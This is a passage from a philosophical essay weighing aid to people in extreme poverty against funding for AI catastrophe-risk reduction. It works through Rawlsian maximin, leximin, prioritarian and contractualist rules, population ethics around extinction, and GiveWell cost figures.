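Some of the benefit may also arrive before a catastrophe could happen. If better food and housing over the next two years account for one of Ben's five extra good years, he keeps that one whatever happens, and the 20% threshold rises to about 21%. *Compensating the dead*, a paper in economics, makes a similar argument about early death in general. Because people who die young are hard to identify beforehand and impossible to compensate afterwards, the paper recommends encouraging people to consume more early in life. If nobody can do much about the risk from AI, the same reasoning would favour cash that Ben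 can spend now over a pension.

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes lowers the threshold, but not by much. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) claims that the argument for reducing catastrophic risks still works, with minor changes, if ex post prioritarianism replaces utilitarianism. That claim is about benefits in the far future, but it also holds for Ben on a small scale. He is worse off dying at 30 than at 50, so years saved from a catastrophe count for more than years added to an already longer life. If the funder values his life by the square root of its good years, removing the whole risk is better for him once *q* exceeds about 18%. If the funder instead uses minus one divided by the number of years, which gives much more priority to shorter lives, the threshold is 12%.

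### How much a catastrophe takes from the poor

The funder has to measure *L* against the life the person would have had without the grant. This matters most for Cleo, who without a net would die of malaria before the catastrophe. Her *L* is zero, so no reduction in AI risk, however large, is as good for her as a net. The argument that AI deaths close the gap is therefore weakest for the people whom poverty will kill soonest.

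If someone else has already bought Cleo's net, she would lose 34 years in a catastrophe, so removing a 10% risk gains her 3.4 years in expectation. The transfer also increases what Ben gains from safety work, but by less, since he then has 25 years to lose instead of 20. Aid and safety work each make the other more valuable, which is a good reason for a government with a large budget to fund both. For a donor with one small grant, the choice depends on what other people are already funding.

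The comparison also depends on when the catastrophe happens. If it came in fifteen years instead of two, Ben would die at 43 and lose only seven years. Removing the whole risk would then help him more than the transfer only if *q* were above about 42%.

In general, a catastrophe would take fewer years from a poor person than from a rich one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that the younger populations of poor countries narrow this gap considerably, since young people have more years ahead of them. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The difference in average remaining years is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

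### What the poor could gain from AI

Bostrom draws a conclusion from this that makes it harder to argue for slowing AI down on behalf of the poor. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, because it brings medicine that stops ageing. Launching it immediately then gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

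The same calculation gives very different answers for Ada and Ben, even if medicine improves much less. Suppose a successful launch would leave each of them with 60 good years to live. Ada is 38 and can expect 42 more years without it, so she gains on average if the risk is below 30%. Ben is 28 and can expect only 22 more, so he gains on average if the risk is below about 63%.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date for AI earlier. People who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and more to gain, and some of them will die if they wait for a safer launch. In many versions of his model, though, the best policy is still to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready, because he expects researchers to learn quickly when they can study the actual system.

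These possible gains strengthen the case for safety research that doesn't delay AI, but weaken the case for delaying it. If AI would give Ben another sixty years, he would lose 58 good years instead of 20 in a catastrophe two years from now. Removing the whole risk would then be better for him than the transfer once *q* exceeds about 8%, assuming the transfer still added five years.

Both effects depend on whether the benefits reach Ben. In Bostrom's models, everyone alive gets the same medicine. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but he leaves that question outside the paper. The assumption of equal access seems optimistic, because many poor children still sleep without a bed net, a far simpler technology than a cure for ageing. If superintelligence kept Ada alive for centuries and did nothing for Ben, he would bear the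 risk of a launch for no benefit.

The result also depends on how the funder values length of life. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but living much longer adds little. On this view, young people have a great deal to lose from a reckless launch while old people have little, and priority for the worse off favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that people find it plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

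Adding up the good years in a whole life, as in the examples about Ada, Ben and Cleo, avoids the full cup view but does not settle who should have priority. Bostrom thinks that in rich countries people around eighty can expect the shortest total lives, because they will miss decades of medical progress. In poor countries so many infants die that newborns may have the worst prospects, and he says the overall result is not obvious without detailed figures.

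In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects strongly to Bostrom's approach. He criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, assuming that people care mainly about their own well-being, and writing nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

A funder who invokes the worst off to justify risking their lives ought to find out whether they would consent to the risk. The calculation gives Ben a reason to accept a 63% chance of death, but he might well refuse, and his refusal would not obviously be a mistake. Haggstrom predicts that most people would think it outrageous to take even a 1% risk in exchange for a thousand-year life. This is a guess, since he offers no survey.

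### When aid reaches only some of the poor

So far, the comparison has treated Ben as the only person at the bottom. Suppose instead that there are ten people exactly like him and only enough money for transfers to nine. The risk is 10%, and safety work would lower it by a hundredth of a percentage point.

| | Expected position of nine people | Expected position of the tenth | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
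| Neither grant | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Transfers to nine people | 52.5 | 48 | 48 | 52.05 |
| Safety work | 48.002 | 48.002 | 48.002 | 48.002 |

The transfers leave the lowest expected position unchanged, because the tenth person gets nothing. Safety work raises it by 0.002 years, which is less than a day. The funder therefore pays for safety under ex ante person maximin, and also under leximin, since the lowest positions do not tie.

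The result holds however small the fall in risk and however generous the transfers, as long as the transfers miss someone in extreme poverty. No charity reaches everyone in extreme poverty, so a supporter of AI safety could claim that even a standard that puts the worst off first favors AI safety over transfers to the poor.

This would be a poor victory, because the funder gives up an expected 40.5 good years, shared among nine very poor people, for a total of 0.02 years shared among ten. The same feature of the rule favoured one more year for Cleo over sixty years for Ada and Ben, so anyone who doubted the rule in that case should doubt it here.

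The result also requires that the person aid misses would live long enough for a catastrophe to hurt them. If the poor are two children in Cleo's situation and the funder can buy a net for only one, the other dies at five whatever happens. Safety work helps neither child. The lowest position is therefore 5 under both options. Leximin then compares the next-lowest position, which is higher with the net, so the funder buys the net.

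The result also depends on whether the funder knows who will miss out. If a lottery decides which nine of the ten people receive transfers, each has a nine-in-ten chance before the draw, so the transfers raise everyone's expected position by 4.05 years. Safety work cannot match that even if it removes the whole risk. After the draw, the expected position of the person left out falls back to 48 and the rule favours safety again, although the same number of people will receive the same amount of money.

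### Comparing what each person stands to gain

Rethink Priorities reaches the opposite conclusion about such cases by comparing what people would gain instead of how well off they would be. The paper explains the method with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones, a technician, is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving very painful electric shocks. Someone could free him by switching off the equipment, but millions of people would then miss ten minutes of the World Cup final. Scanlon thinks the person should free Jones, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as serious as his and the viewers cannot combine their small complaints into a large one.

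In the paper, the strength of a person's claim depends at least partly on how much the grant would raise that person's expected well-being. Ben's claim to a transfer is worth 4.5 years and his claim to safety work is worth 20*d*, the same quantities as in the threshold formula. In the ten-person case, each of the nine has a claim to the transfers worth 4.5 years, while everyone's claim to safety work is worth 0.002. A contractualist who reasons this way funds the transfers. The tenth person's poverty does not change the answer, because safety work would do almost nothing for that person either.

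The theory can let the number of people matter when their claims are closer in size. The paper suggests that saving enough people from permanent paralysis could outweigh saving one person's life, but that preventing papercuts never could, however many people were spared. By that standard, a claim worth less than a day seems too small to compete with one worth 4.5 years, however many people have it. If safety work removed the whole 10% risk, each person's claim to it would be worth 2 years. That is much closer to 4.5 years, so protecting a very large population might then outweigh the transfers.

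Discounting each claim by its probability is the disputable step. If a catastrophe happens, Ben loses twenty years, which is a much more serious complaint than missing a transfer worth five years. A contractualist who judged complaints by what happens to people, instead of by their chances, would have more reason to worry about AI. The paper assumes that the version of contractualism based on chances is the most plausible, partly because it lets a society accept very small risks to many people, such as those from ordinary, useful activities.

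### Judging the poor as a class

The other way to avoid the odd result about the tenth person is to judge the poor as a class by their average expectations. In the example, the average is 52.05 with transfers and 48.002 with safety, so the transfers win easily. If aid reaches a share *k* of the class, safety work is better when

*d* × *L* > *k* × *b* × (1 − *q*).

The table gives the break-even point for people in Ben's situation when *q* is 10%.

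| Share of the class that aid reaches | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.5 |
| Half | 11.25 |
| A tenth | 2.25 |
| A hundredth | 0.225 |

The top two rows are impossible, since there are only ten points of risk to remove. Further down, safety work starts to look feasible. Aid gives a large benefit to the people it reaches, while safety work gives a very small one to the whole class, so the comparison depends on the size of each group. A real grant would reach a tiny fraction of the 811 million people in extreme poverty if spent on aid, or lower AI risk by a tiny amount if spent on safety work. We need actual figures to tell which is smaller.

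If the class has a fixed size, averaging its members' years of life ranks the two grants the same way as adding those years up. The funder then acts like a utilitarian who counts only the poor, and gives no priority to the worse-off members of the class. This will disappoint people who adopted the difference principle because they dislike letting gains to some make up for losses to others.

Even so, this reading is closest to Rawls, who compares the prospects of classes rather than the fates of particular people. The result should therefore not depend on whether the tenth person is the one who misses out. Ex ante person maximin also uses expectations, but it lets a single overlooked person sway the result in a way Rawls never intended.

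### The youngest victims

If a catastrophe killed everyone at once, the worst off by length of life would be the babies born just before it, whether their parents were rich or poor. A funder who averages the lowest position in each state would be protecting those babies, as in the example with one-year-old Dora.

Caring about these children is reasonable, but it is concern for the young and no longer has much to do with poverty. Many of the youngest victims would be poor, because poor countries have younger populations, but saving a rich baby would count just as much. A donor who set out to help people living on $3 a day and ended up funding AI safety for this reason would have changed their aim.

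Comparing classes takes poverty into account. If everyone died at once, the poor class would still be worse off on average, because its members are younger and would have had harder lives. Its claim to protection would then depend on the ordinary threshold, with no additional weight for the shortest lives.

### Whether a short life is a low position for Rawls

Every calculation so far has counted good years, but length of life is not on Rawls's list of primary goods. He calls health and vigour natural goods. The organisation of society influences them but controls them less directly than it does rights and income, so he leaves them out of the index he uses to compare classes.

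Whether death lowers a person's position on that index depends on how one reads it. If the index records income per year, an early death may not lower the class's position, because the survivors' incomes may stay the same. That reading fails to register the death as a loss, as does a count of people in extreme poverty, which falls when one of them dies.

Expectations are more naturally read as covering a whole life. Rawls describes citizens as taking part in society throughout their lives, and someone who dies at thirty has fewer years to earn income and use their liberties. Suppose Ben lives on $2.50 a day. Dying twenty years early costs him about $18,250 in income. Safety work is then worth more to him than a $1,000 cash transfer now if it cuts the risk of that early death by more than about 5.5 percentage points. So a threshold still exists when the funder measures Ben's position in money,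 but this measure treats his death mainly as a loss of earnings, which seems a poor account of what is bad about dying.

Killing fits better under Rawls's first principle, that of equal basic liberties. This principle covers freedom of the person, which includes freedom from physical assault and dismemberment. A society that allowed companies to build machines likely to kill its citizens would arguably fail to protect that freedom. The companies could not easily appeal to their own liberties, because Rawls denies that freedom of contract and the right to own means of production are basic.

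If this is right, the threshold formula may not apply. The first principle takes priority, so no increase in Ben's income could justify exposing him to the danger. AI safety would come first for everyone equally, and the argument for it would not depend on the least advantaged in particular.

Public rules define the basic liberties, and a risk of being killed by accident does not obviously infringe them. Every society permits driving, for example, even though it kills people. If any increase in the risk of death counted as an infringement, a government would have to spend its whole budget on protection before it could help the poor at all. The first principle therefore needs a threshold for how large a risk must be before it applies, and setting one brings back the probabilities that the priority of liberty seemed to make unnecessary.

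Aid may also have a claim to priority over the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls suggested in his later work that a just constitution would guarantee the social minimum people need to make effective use of their basic liberties. A child who dies of malaria at five never gets to use those liberties. If the essentials include protection from a lethal technology, they seem to include survival through childhood too, at least within a single society.

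Rawls discusses protection against shared dangers more directly in a passage on public health and national defence. He thinks people should usually judge such measures from the position of equal citizens, by a principle of the common interest. He considers the objection that the better off gain more from these measures because they have more to lose, and replies that this can be ignored if the existing inequalities are just. This reply would apply to AI safety in a just world. But the inequalities between Ada and Cleo are unjust by most standards, including many weaker than Rawls's, so it matters that the protection would give one of them forty more years and the other, without a bed net, none.

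## Counting people who would never be born

The comparisons so far cover only people who are alive or about to be born when a catastrophe happens. Extinction would also prevent every later life, and for many people that is the main reason to fear it. A funder following outcome maximin can count this loss by adding up the years that later people would have lived. The loss is harder to count under person maximin, which compares people's positions, because someone who never exists has no position.

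### Two histories

Suppose Cleo has a bed net, and an AI catastrophe may come in two years. If it comes, Ada, Ben and Cleo are the last people. If it doesn't, a hundred more people are born. Ninety-nine of them live 80 good years each, and one dies at age two of an untreatable illness.

| | Ada, Ben and Cleo | Later people | Total years | Lowest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History ends | 40, 30, 6 | None | 76 | 6 |
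| History continues | 80, 50, 40 | 99 with 80, one with 2 | 8,092 | 2 |

If the funder ranks only the people who exist in each history, person maximin favours extinction by 6 to 2. Leximin does too, because the lowest positions don't tie. Yet Ada, Ben and Cleo all live longer if history continues, and almost everyone after them has a long life.

The funder could instead compare only the three people who exist in both histories, which favours survival. But then it would not matter whether the later people lived for eighty years or eight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a less extreme position, the weak person-affecting view, which counts all the people who actually exist at some time, and only them. The figures 6 and 2 came from counting this way.

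We could also give people who never exist a position of zero. Then the history that ends has a hundred zeros, so survival is better. But every history leaves out some people who could have existed, so if they all have positions of zero, the lowest position can never rise above zero. It is also unclear what the zero means. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, doubt that it makes sense to ask whether someone is better off existing than never existing.

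### Why later people can only lower the minimum

Adding numbers to a list can lower its minimum but cannot raise it, so under person maximin, later generations never count in favour of survival. Any reason to prevent extinction must come from people who will exist anyway, such as Cleo, who would have 40 good years instead of 6.

In the real world, newborn deaths keep the lowest number of good years close to zero in both histories, so the comparison depends on whether some lives contain so much suffering that they are worse than nothing. Suppose each later life has one chance in a trillion of being worse than any life so far. About ten thousand of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's calculation would then be worse, so a long future would almost certainly lower the minimum, even if nearly everyone in it flourished.

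This conclusion has exceptions. Survival would not lower the minimum if people could guarantee that no later life would be worse than the worst one so far. Extinction might be worse than survival if it came about through prolonged suffering, or if surviving people would have prevented even worse lives among animals.

A defender of Rawls can reply that the difference principle judges institutions, not every act that affects who is badly off. Otherwise it would forbid almost everything, including most decisions to have a child, since any child might turn out to be very badly off. This seems right as a reading of Rawls, but it does not help a donor who has adopted person maximin as a rule for grants. It also does not completely settle the matter for governments, because laws about AI are institutions and could affect whether later generations exist.

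### Häyry's argument against having children

The philosopher Matti Häyry similarly argues in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (2004) that having children is irrational, and suggests that counsellors could tell people considering it that it is all right not to. In *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?* (2022), he explains that by rationality he meant maximin caution in the spirit of Rawls. The worst possible result of having a child is that the child's life is miserable. Since every birth carries that risk, he concludes that having children is always irrational.

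This is outcome maximin applied to a single couple, and Harsanyi's plane crash objection holds here too. The rule has the same result whether one child in ten would be miserable or one in a billion. Häyry argues separately that reproduction is immoral because everyone suffers at some time and people should not cause avoidable suffering. That argument does not need maximin, but it depends on giving no weight to the good things in a life that might make up for the suffering.

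Häyry also describes his rule as minimising the probability of the greatest harm, which is a different rule. The two rules agree for a couple deciding whether to have a child, because not having one reduces the probability to zero. The difference matters for AI safety, because a grant that lowers the risk without eliminating it has some value under the second rule.

If everyone followed Häyry's advice, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. The worst outcome might then be that the last generation ages with nobody younger to grow food or look after the sick. A society following outcome maximin would have to consider this problem, though a couple deciding alone can ignore it.

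### Choosing a critical level

Economists have tried to extend maximin and leximin to populations of different sizes. Zuber (2018), in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism*, reports that Walter Bossert's version of maximin compares populations only by their worst-off member, regardless of size. By this rule, a world containing one person with seven good years is better than the continuing history of 103 people, because someone in that history has only two good years.

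Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Leximin population ethics*, propose a version of leximin with a critical level. Adding a person at this level, without affecting anyone else, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. To compare two histories, the funder can therefore add imaginary people at the critical level to the history with fewer people until the numbers match, and then apply leximin. In the example, the funder adds a hundred imaginary people to the history that ends, alongside Ada, Ben and Cleo.

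Suppose the funder can vary how long the unlucky later child lives. The table shows when extinction is the better history.

| Critical level, in good years | Extinction is better if the worst later life is |
|---|---|
| −10 | Below −10 |
| 0 | Below 0 |
| 5 | Below 5 |
| 20 | Below 6 |

In the last row, the threshold is 6 instead of 20 because Cleo's six years are then the lowest position in the history that ends.

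With a level of 5, a single child who dies at two is enough to make extinction better, and any realistic future would contain many such children. A catastrophe would also cut short the lives of young children, but only once, while a long future would contain more early deaths every year. With a level of 0, these short lives don't count against survival if they are good on the whole, but a single life that is worse than nothing can. A level of −10 favors survival in more cases, but only by counting it as an improvement to add a person at −5, whose life is bad for them.

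A funder who lowers the critical level to make survival attractive also has to accept enormous sacrifices by existing people to add even one person. Zuber points out that under critical-level leximin, any population with excellent lives is worse than one with an extra person in which everyone is barely above the level. If the level is 0, three people with 80 good years each are a worse outcome than four people with one good year each.

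Blackorby and his co-authors still prefer a fixed level to a rival version of leximin with a variable level. They derive their rule partly from the requirement that the well-being of the dead should not affect the choice between policies. This answers one of the earlier worries about the fixed floor, since a baby who died in 1850 no longer affects the ranking, though babies who will die next year still can.

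Zuber's own proposal is to multiply the lowest position, if it is above zero, by a weight that never falls as the population grows. If the lowest position is zero or below, the number of people makes no difference. In the example, the lowest position is 6 for three people and 2 for 103, so survival is better only if the weight for 103 people is more than three times the weight for three. If the weight equals the number of people, survival scores 206 and extinction scores 18. If the weight can never exceed 2, extinction ranks higher, even if the future contained a trillion people.

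Zuber proves, however, that his rule avoids the repugnant conclusion only if the weight has a limit. The repugnant conclusion, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. But a funder who accepts the limit also has to accept that extinction is sometimes better than a very long future with a slightly worse minimum. So none of these rules shows that extinction is bad because it prevents people from being born, unless the funder first decides separately what an additional life is worth.

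### Saving for later generations

Rawls did not use the difference principle to decide what people owe to later generations. Suppose the first generation could consume 50 per person and leave the next with 50, or consume 45 and leave the next with 70. Comparing these options by their lowest position favours not saving, because the lowest position is 50 without saving and 45 with it. Later generations cannot go back and help the first. Rawls observed that the difference principle would imply, if anything, that nobody should save, so a society that began poor would stay poor.

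Rawls proposed a just savings principle instead. In the 2020 talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen explains that justice requires each generation to save only as much as is needed to build and support just institutions. Once a society has the means to maintain those institutions, it has no duty to become richer. Rawls wanted to avoid the demands of utilitarian theories of saving. Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy for utilitarians is to save at least two-thirds of economic output.

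Rawls had trouble deriving even this modest principle from the original position. He assumed that the people there all belong to one generation, without knowing which, and that each wants as many primary goods as possible. Nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved, so they would apparently save nothing. In *A Theory of Justice* he solved the problem by supposing that they represent family lines and care about their descendants.

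The philosopher Jane English, who had studied with Rawls, objected to this assumption in a paper published in 1977. It does not specify how strongly people care about their descendants, so it cannot show how much they should save, and it leaves out people without children. She thought Rawls did not need it. His theory is about which principles would be right if everyone followed them, so people in the original position can assume that earlier generations followed whatever principle they choose. If they choose to save, they also benefit from what earlier generations saved. Rawls accepted the correction, and in his later work the right principle is one that the members of any generation would adopt and want all earlier generations to have followed.

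This works less well when saving affects who is born. Policies affect which partners people meet and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. Anyone glad to be alive might therefore want earlier generations to have done exactly what they did, including their wars and waste, because otherwise that person would never have been born. But it would be absurd to conclude that those generations acted justly.

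### The first generation's choice

Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a more serious difficulty. Suppose the first generation can either have descendants and save for them, or save nothing and have none. If it saves, the second generation will be much richer than the first could ever be. The people in the original position know that their choice determines whether the second generation exists. Since they already exist, their own existence cannot depend on that choice, so they can work out that they are the first generation. They want as much as possible for themselves, so they choose to have no descendants. Rawls's later condition, that they must want any earlier generation to have followed the same principle, does not rule this out, because there was no earlier generation.

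Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that the veil of ignorance does not always have to hide which generation people belong to, because its purpose is to hide facts that would let people favour themselves over others. If the first generation has no descendants, its members are the only people who will ever exist, so none of them can gain an advantage over the rest by learning which generation they belong to.

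Their solution is to change how people in the original position think about choosing. Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the act that they would be happiest to learn they were going to choose. The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she predicted that the player would take it alone. Taking only the closed box cannot change what is in it, but it is excellent evidence that the million is there.

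Gustafsson and Mogensen suppose that the people in the original position reason in the second way and treat their choice only as evidence about their society. Choosing to save is then good news, because it suggests that earlier generations saved too. If they choose to have no descendants, they must belong to the poor first generation, whereas if they choose the other principle, they may belong to a richer one.

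Suppose the first generation has 60 per person if it has no descendants. If it has descendants and saves for them, it has 50 per person and a second generation of the same size has 100. People who think they are equally likely to belong to either generation expect 75 if there are descendants, so they choose to have them. But people who follow maximin compare the worst positions they might occupy, 60 and 50, and choose to be the last generation. Maximin favours extinction here even though evidential reasoning stops them from inferring who they are.

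Gustafsson and Mogensen argue that, given a further assumption about how the parties make a sequence of choices, the parties would choose average utilitarianism rather than maximin. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being. In the two histories above, the average is about 25 good years if history ends and 79 if it continues, so survival is much better on this view. But that result depends on how good the later lives are. If the hundred later people had 20 good years each, the average would fall to about 21 and extinction would be better, even though those people's lives would be worth living and Ada, Ben and Cleo would still live longer than if history ended.

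### Whether there must be successors

A duty to save for successors does not by itself include a duty to have any. Similarly, parents must feed any child they have, but this doesn't oblige them to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that later people can have rights against people alive now, such as a right to subsistence, without having a right to be brought into existence. If those people are never born, the present generation has not violated their rights.

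Rawls comes closest to requiring successors when he describes society as a system of cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. A generation with a duty to preserve just institutions can hardly fulfil it by leaving nobody to run them. But Rawls seems to assume this continuity rather than derive it from his theory. He asks how generations should treat one another, given that there will be several. English thought that justice might never require a very poor society to begin the saving that leads to centuries of progress. People might want that progress for other reasons, such as the value of culture, and the same could be true of humanity's survival.

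An uncomfortable consequence of the duty's limit is that reckless AI development wrongs later people if it leaves them with ruined institutions, but not if it kills everyone, because then no later people exist to be wronged. The people it kills have a very strong complaint, but that complaint is about their own lives and was already counted in the earlier comparisons.

### From priority to absolute priority

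In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They think prioritarians can accept the argument too, which is plausible when the priority is limited and the numbers are very large. They estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives on average, and that $100 spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is worth as much as saving 100 lives, even on the most restricted of their three estimates of the future population. For bed nets to be the better use of the money, saving a malaria victim would have to count for more than 4,000 times as much as saving a future person, or 40 million times as much on their middle estimate.

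These figures are very uncertain. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence about how cost-effective AI safety work is. But if the figures are anywhere near right, ordinary priority for the worse off makes little difference.

Maximin differs because it gives the worst off absolute priority. Suppose a grant can either raise Cleo from 5 good years to 40, or give each of many future people, who will exist either way, 80 good years instead of 70. The table shows how many future people would have to benefit for the second option to be better, under increasingly strong forms of priority.

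| Value of a life of *w* good years | Future people needed |
|---|---|
| *w* (no priority) | 4 |
| √*w* | 8 |
| −1/*w* | 99 |
| −1/*w*³ | About 8,300 |
| Person maximin | No number is enough |

A large enough future population outweighs Cleo under every form of priority except the last. Greaves and MacAskill's claim does not extend to maximin, because their argument depends on large numbers and maximin gives no weight to numbers.

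The claim also needs more support in the case of extinction, even for prioritarians, because people who never exist are not badly off, and giving priority to the worse off does not by itself make their absence worse. Greaves and MacAskill base the claim on the idea that aversion to risk strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes, and say that similar remarks apply to prioritarianism. But a prioritarian's ranking also depends heavily on the value given to an extra life. The function −1/*w* gives every life a negative value, so the history that ends scores −0.225, higher than the continuing one at about −1.8. To avoid favouring extinction, a prioritarian who uses this function has to add a constant to the value of each life, which amounts to choosing a critical level.

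Greaves and MacAskill recognise that preventing extinction may matter less on some views about population, but they answer that some AI disasters would not reduce the population. An AI system that took control of civilisation might settle other planets and create a vast number of beings whose lives could go well or badly. Preventing that kind of disaster would improve lives that exist either way, so the funder would not have to decide how much it matters if someone is never born.

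Person maximin could give a strong reason to fund such work if, without it, some people or other beings would live the worst lives in history under the AI's control. The reason would hold however few of them there were, but it would disappear if someone just as badly off existed anyway. It would not be a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, since extinction would prevent those lives too.

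## Comparing a donation and a public policy with current figures

Rethink Priorities' paper on contractualism is the closest published comparison of bed nets with work to prevent extinction. It compares how much people stand to gain, which is different from a maximin rule because the person with the most to gain is not always the worst off.

The argument extends the case of Jones in the transmitter room to risks. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Someone can remove either Amy's risk or the others', but not both. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths on average, and helping Amy would prevent half a death. Rethink Priorities thinks a contractualist should probably still help Amy, because none of the 200 has nearly as much to gain. The paper allows that 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying could outweigh one person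 with a 50% chance.

If all these lives are otherwise alike, ex ante person maximin also favours Amy, who has the worst prospects. But suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of dying, which the helper could lower only to 59%. Person maximin then favours Ruth, because her expected position is the lowest whatever happens to Amy. Amy still has the stronger claim, since she would gain fifty times as much. Some contractualists give extra weight to people with poor prospects, but they would have to multiply Ruth's claim by more than fifty to agree with person maximin.

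The paper then applies this reasoning to donations. Giving to a malaria charity lowers a serious risk for several people, while giving to work against extinction lowers a similar risk for everyone, but by a far smaller amount. According to the paper, people commonly assume that such work might cut the risk by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point).

They concede that AI safety would take priority if the risk were high enough, the work lowered it enough, and the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill people now alive. They doubt that most people believe all three conditions hold, because estimates of AI risk vary widely and many are low.

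### Donors who cannot say whom they will help

The person helping Amy knows who she is, but most donors to the Against Malaria Foundation do not know which children will get nets, or which of those children would otherwise have died. Rethink Priorities compares such a donation to choosing people at random in some region and giving each of them a net. This lowers the risk of dying for everyone in the region, which Rethink Priorities considers enough for its argument, even if each person's risk falls only slightly.

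It does not seem to be enough. Amy wins because her gain is much larger than anyone else's, whereas a donation that might reach any of several million people gives each of them a very small gain.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, approved in May 2026 for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths and to add about 46 million nets to those that people would have received anyway. That is roughly $4,100 per death prevented, and one death prevented for every 690 additional nets. Without the grant, about 74 million people would have gone without nets.

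At that price, $1 million prevents about 240 deaths. The table shows what this means for each person who might benefit, if a fifth of the 74 million people are under five and get all the benefit, and if two people share each net.

| Who might benefit | Average fall in each person's chance of dying |
|---|---|
| Everyone in extreme poverty | 3 in 10 million |
| The 74 million Congolese people without nets | 33 in 10 million |
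| The children under five among them | 160 in 10 million |
| The people who sleep under the additional nets | 7,300 in 10 million |

The same deaths are prevented in every row, but the claims in the bottom row are more than 2,000 times as strong as those in the top row. If $1 million of safety work lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by 3 in 10 million, it would be as good as nets according to the top row and far worse according to the bottom row.

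A contractualist needs a reason to choose one of these rows. If the choice depends on what the donor knows, a donor could weaken a child's claim by not finding out where the money goes, which is an odd result. Using what the charity's staff know when they hand out the nets avoids this and favours aid. A contractualist could also judge by results, since the donation will almost certainly save some particular child. Rethink Priorities cites work by the philosopher Emma Curran arguing that this version of contractualism also favours helping people in need today over working to prevent extinction.

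Cash transfers avoid much of the difficulty. The charity can identify the recipients, and they benefit even if they would never have caught malaria. The argument about Amy therefore works fairly well for a donor who thinks about particular recipients, but it is of little use to a donor who wants to compare classes, as Rawls did.

### The break-even point for the poor as a class

The comparison is simplest for a class of people who would lose as many good years to malaria as to an AI catastrophe. The years cancel out, so the funder only has to compare how much each option lowers the probability of death. If preventing a death costs *c* dollars and the class has *N* members, spending *M* dollars on aid lowers the average member's chance of dying by *M*/(*c* × *N*). Safety work is as good for the class if the same money lowers *q*, the probability of an AI catastrophe, by that amount.

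In round figures, $1 million saves 200 people at $5,000 per death prevented. Averaged over a class of 700 million, that gives each person about a 2.9 in 10 million chance of being saved. Safety work therefore breaks even if $1 billion lowers *q* by about 0.029 percentage points, assuming that a thousand times the money has a thousand times the effect.

Current figures can replace these assumptions. The class would be the 811 million people the World Bank counts as living in extreme poverty. The cost of preventing a death is $4,100 for the Congo grant. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) reports average costs per death prevented for the grants GiveWell made from 2022 to 2024: $5,500 for nets, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

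| Cost per death prevented | Size of the class | Fall in *q* that $1 billion must buy, in hundredths of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 700 million | 2.9 |
| $4,100 | 700 million | 3.5 |
| $5,000 | 811 million | 2.5 |
| $4,100 | 811 million | 3.0 |
| $5,500 | 811 million | 2.2 |
| $3,500 | 811 million | 3.5 |

Updating both inputs hardly changes the answer, because the two changes largely offset each other. Cheaper nets let the same aid money save more people. The larger worst-off class increases the number of people safety work protects, but not the number the aid money saves.

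The Congo grant's cost per death prevented is uncertain. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its standard benchmark, but the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If the cost per death prevented varied inversely with these multiples, it would range from roughly $3,200 to $12,200, and the break-even point would range from 3.9 down to 1.0 hundredths of a percentage point. GiveWell also warns that such a large grant might lead other funders to spend less on nets.

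The assumption of equal years probably overstates the case for safety work. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 610,000 malaria deaths in 2024, more than 70% of them among African children under five. A child saved by a net may gain more years than the average poor person would lose in a catastrophe. If the child gains 60 good years and the average person would lose 40, the break-even point rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The chance that an AI catastrophe would kill the child anyway lowers the break-even point, but by less. If *q* is 10%, the point falls from 3.0 to no lower than 2.7.

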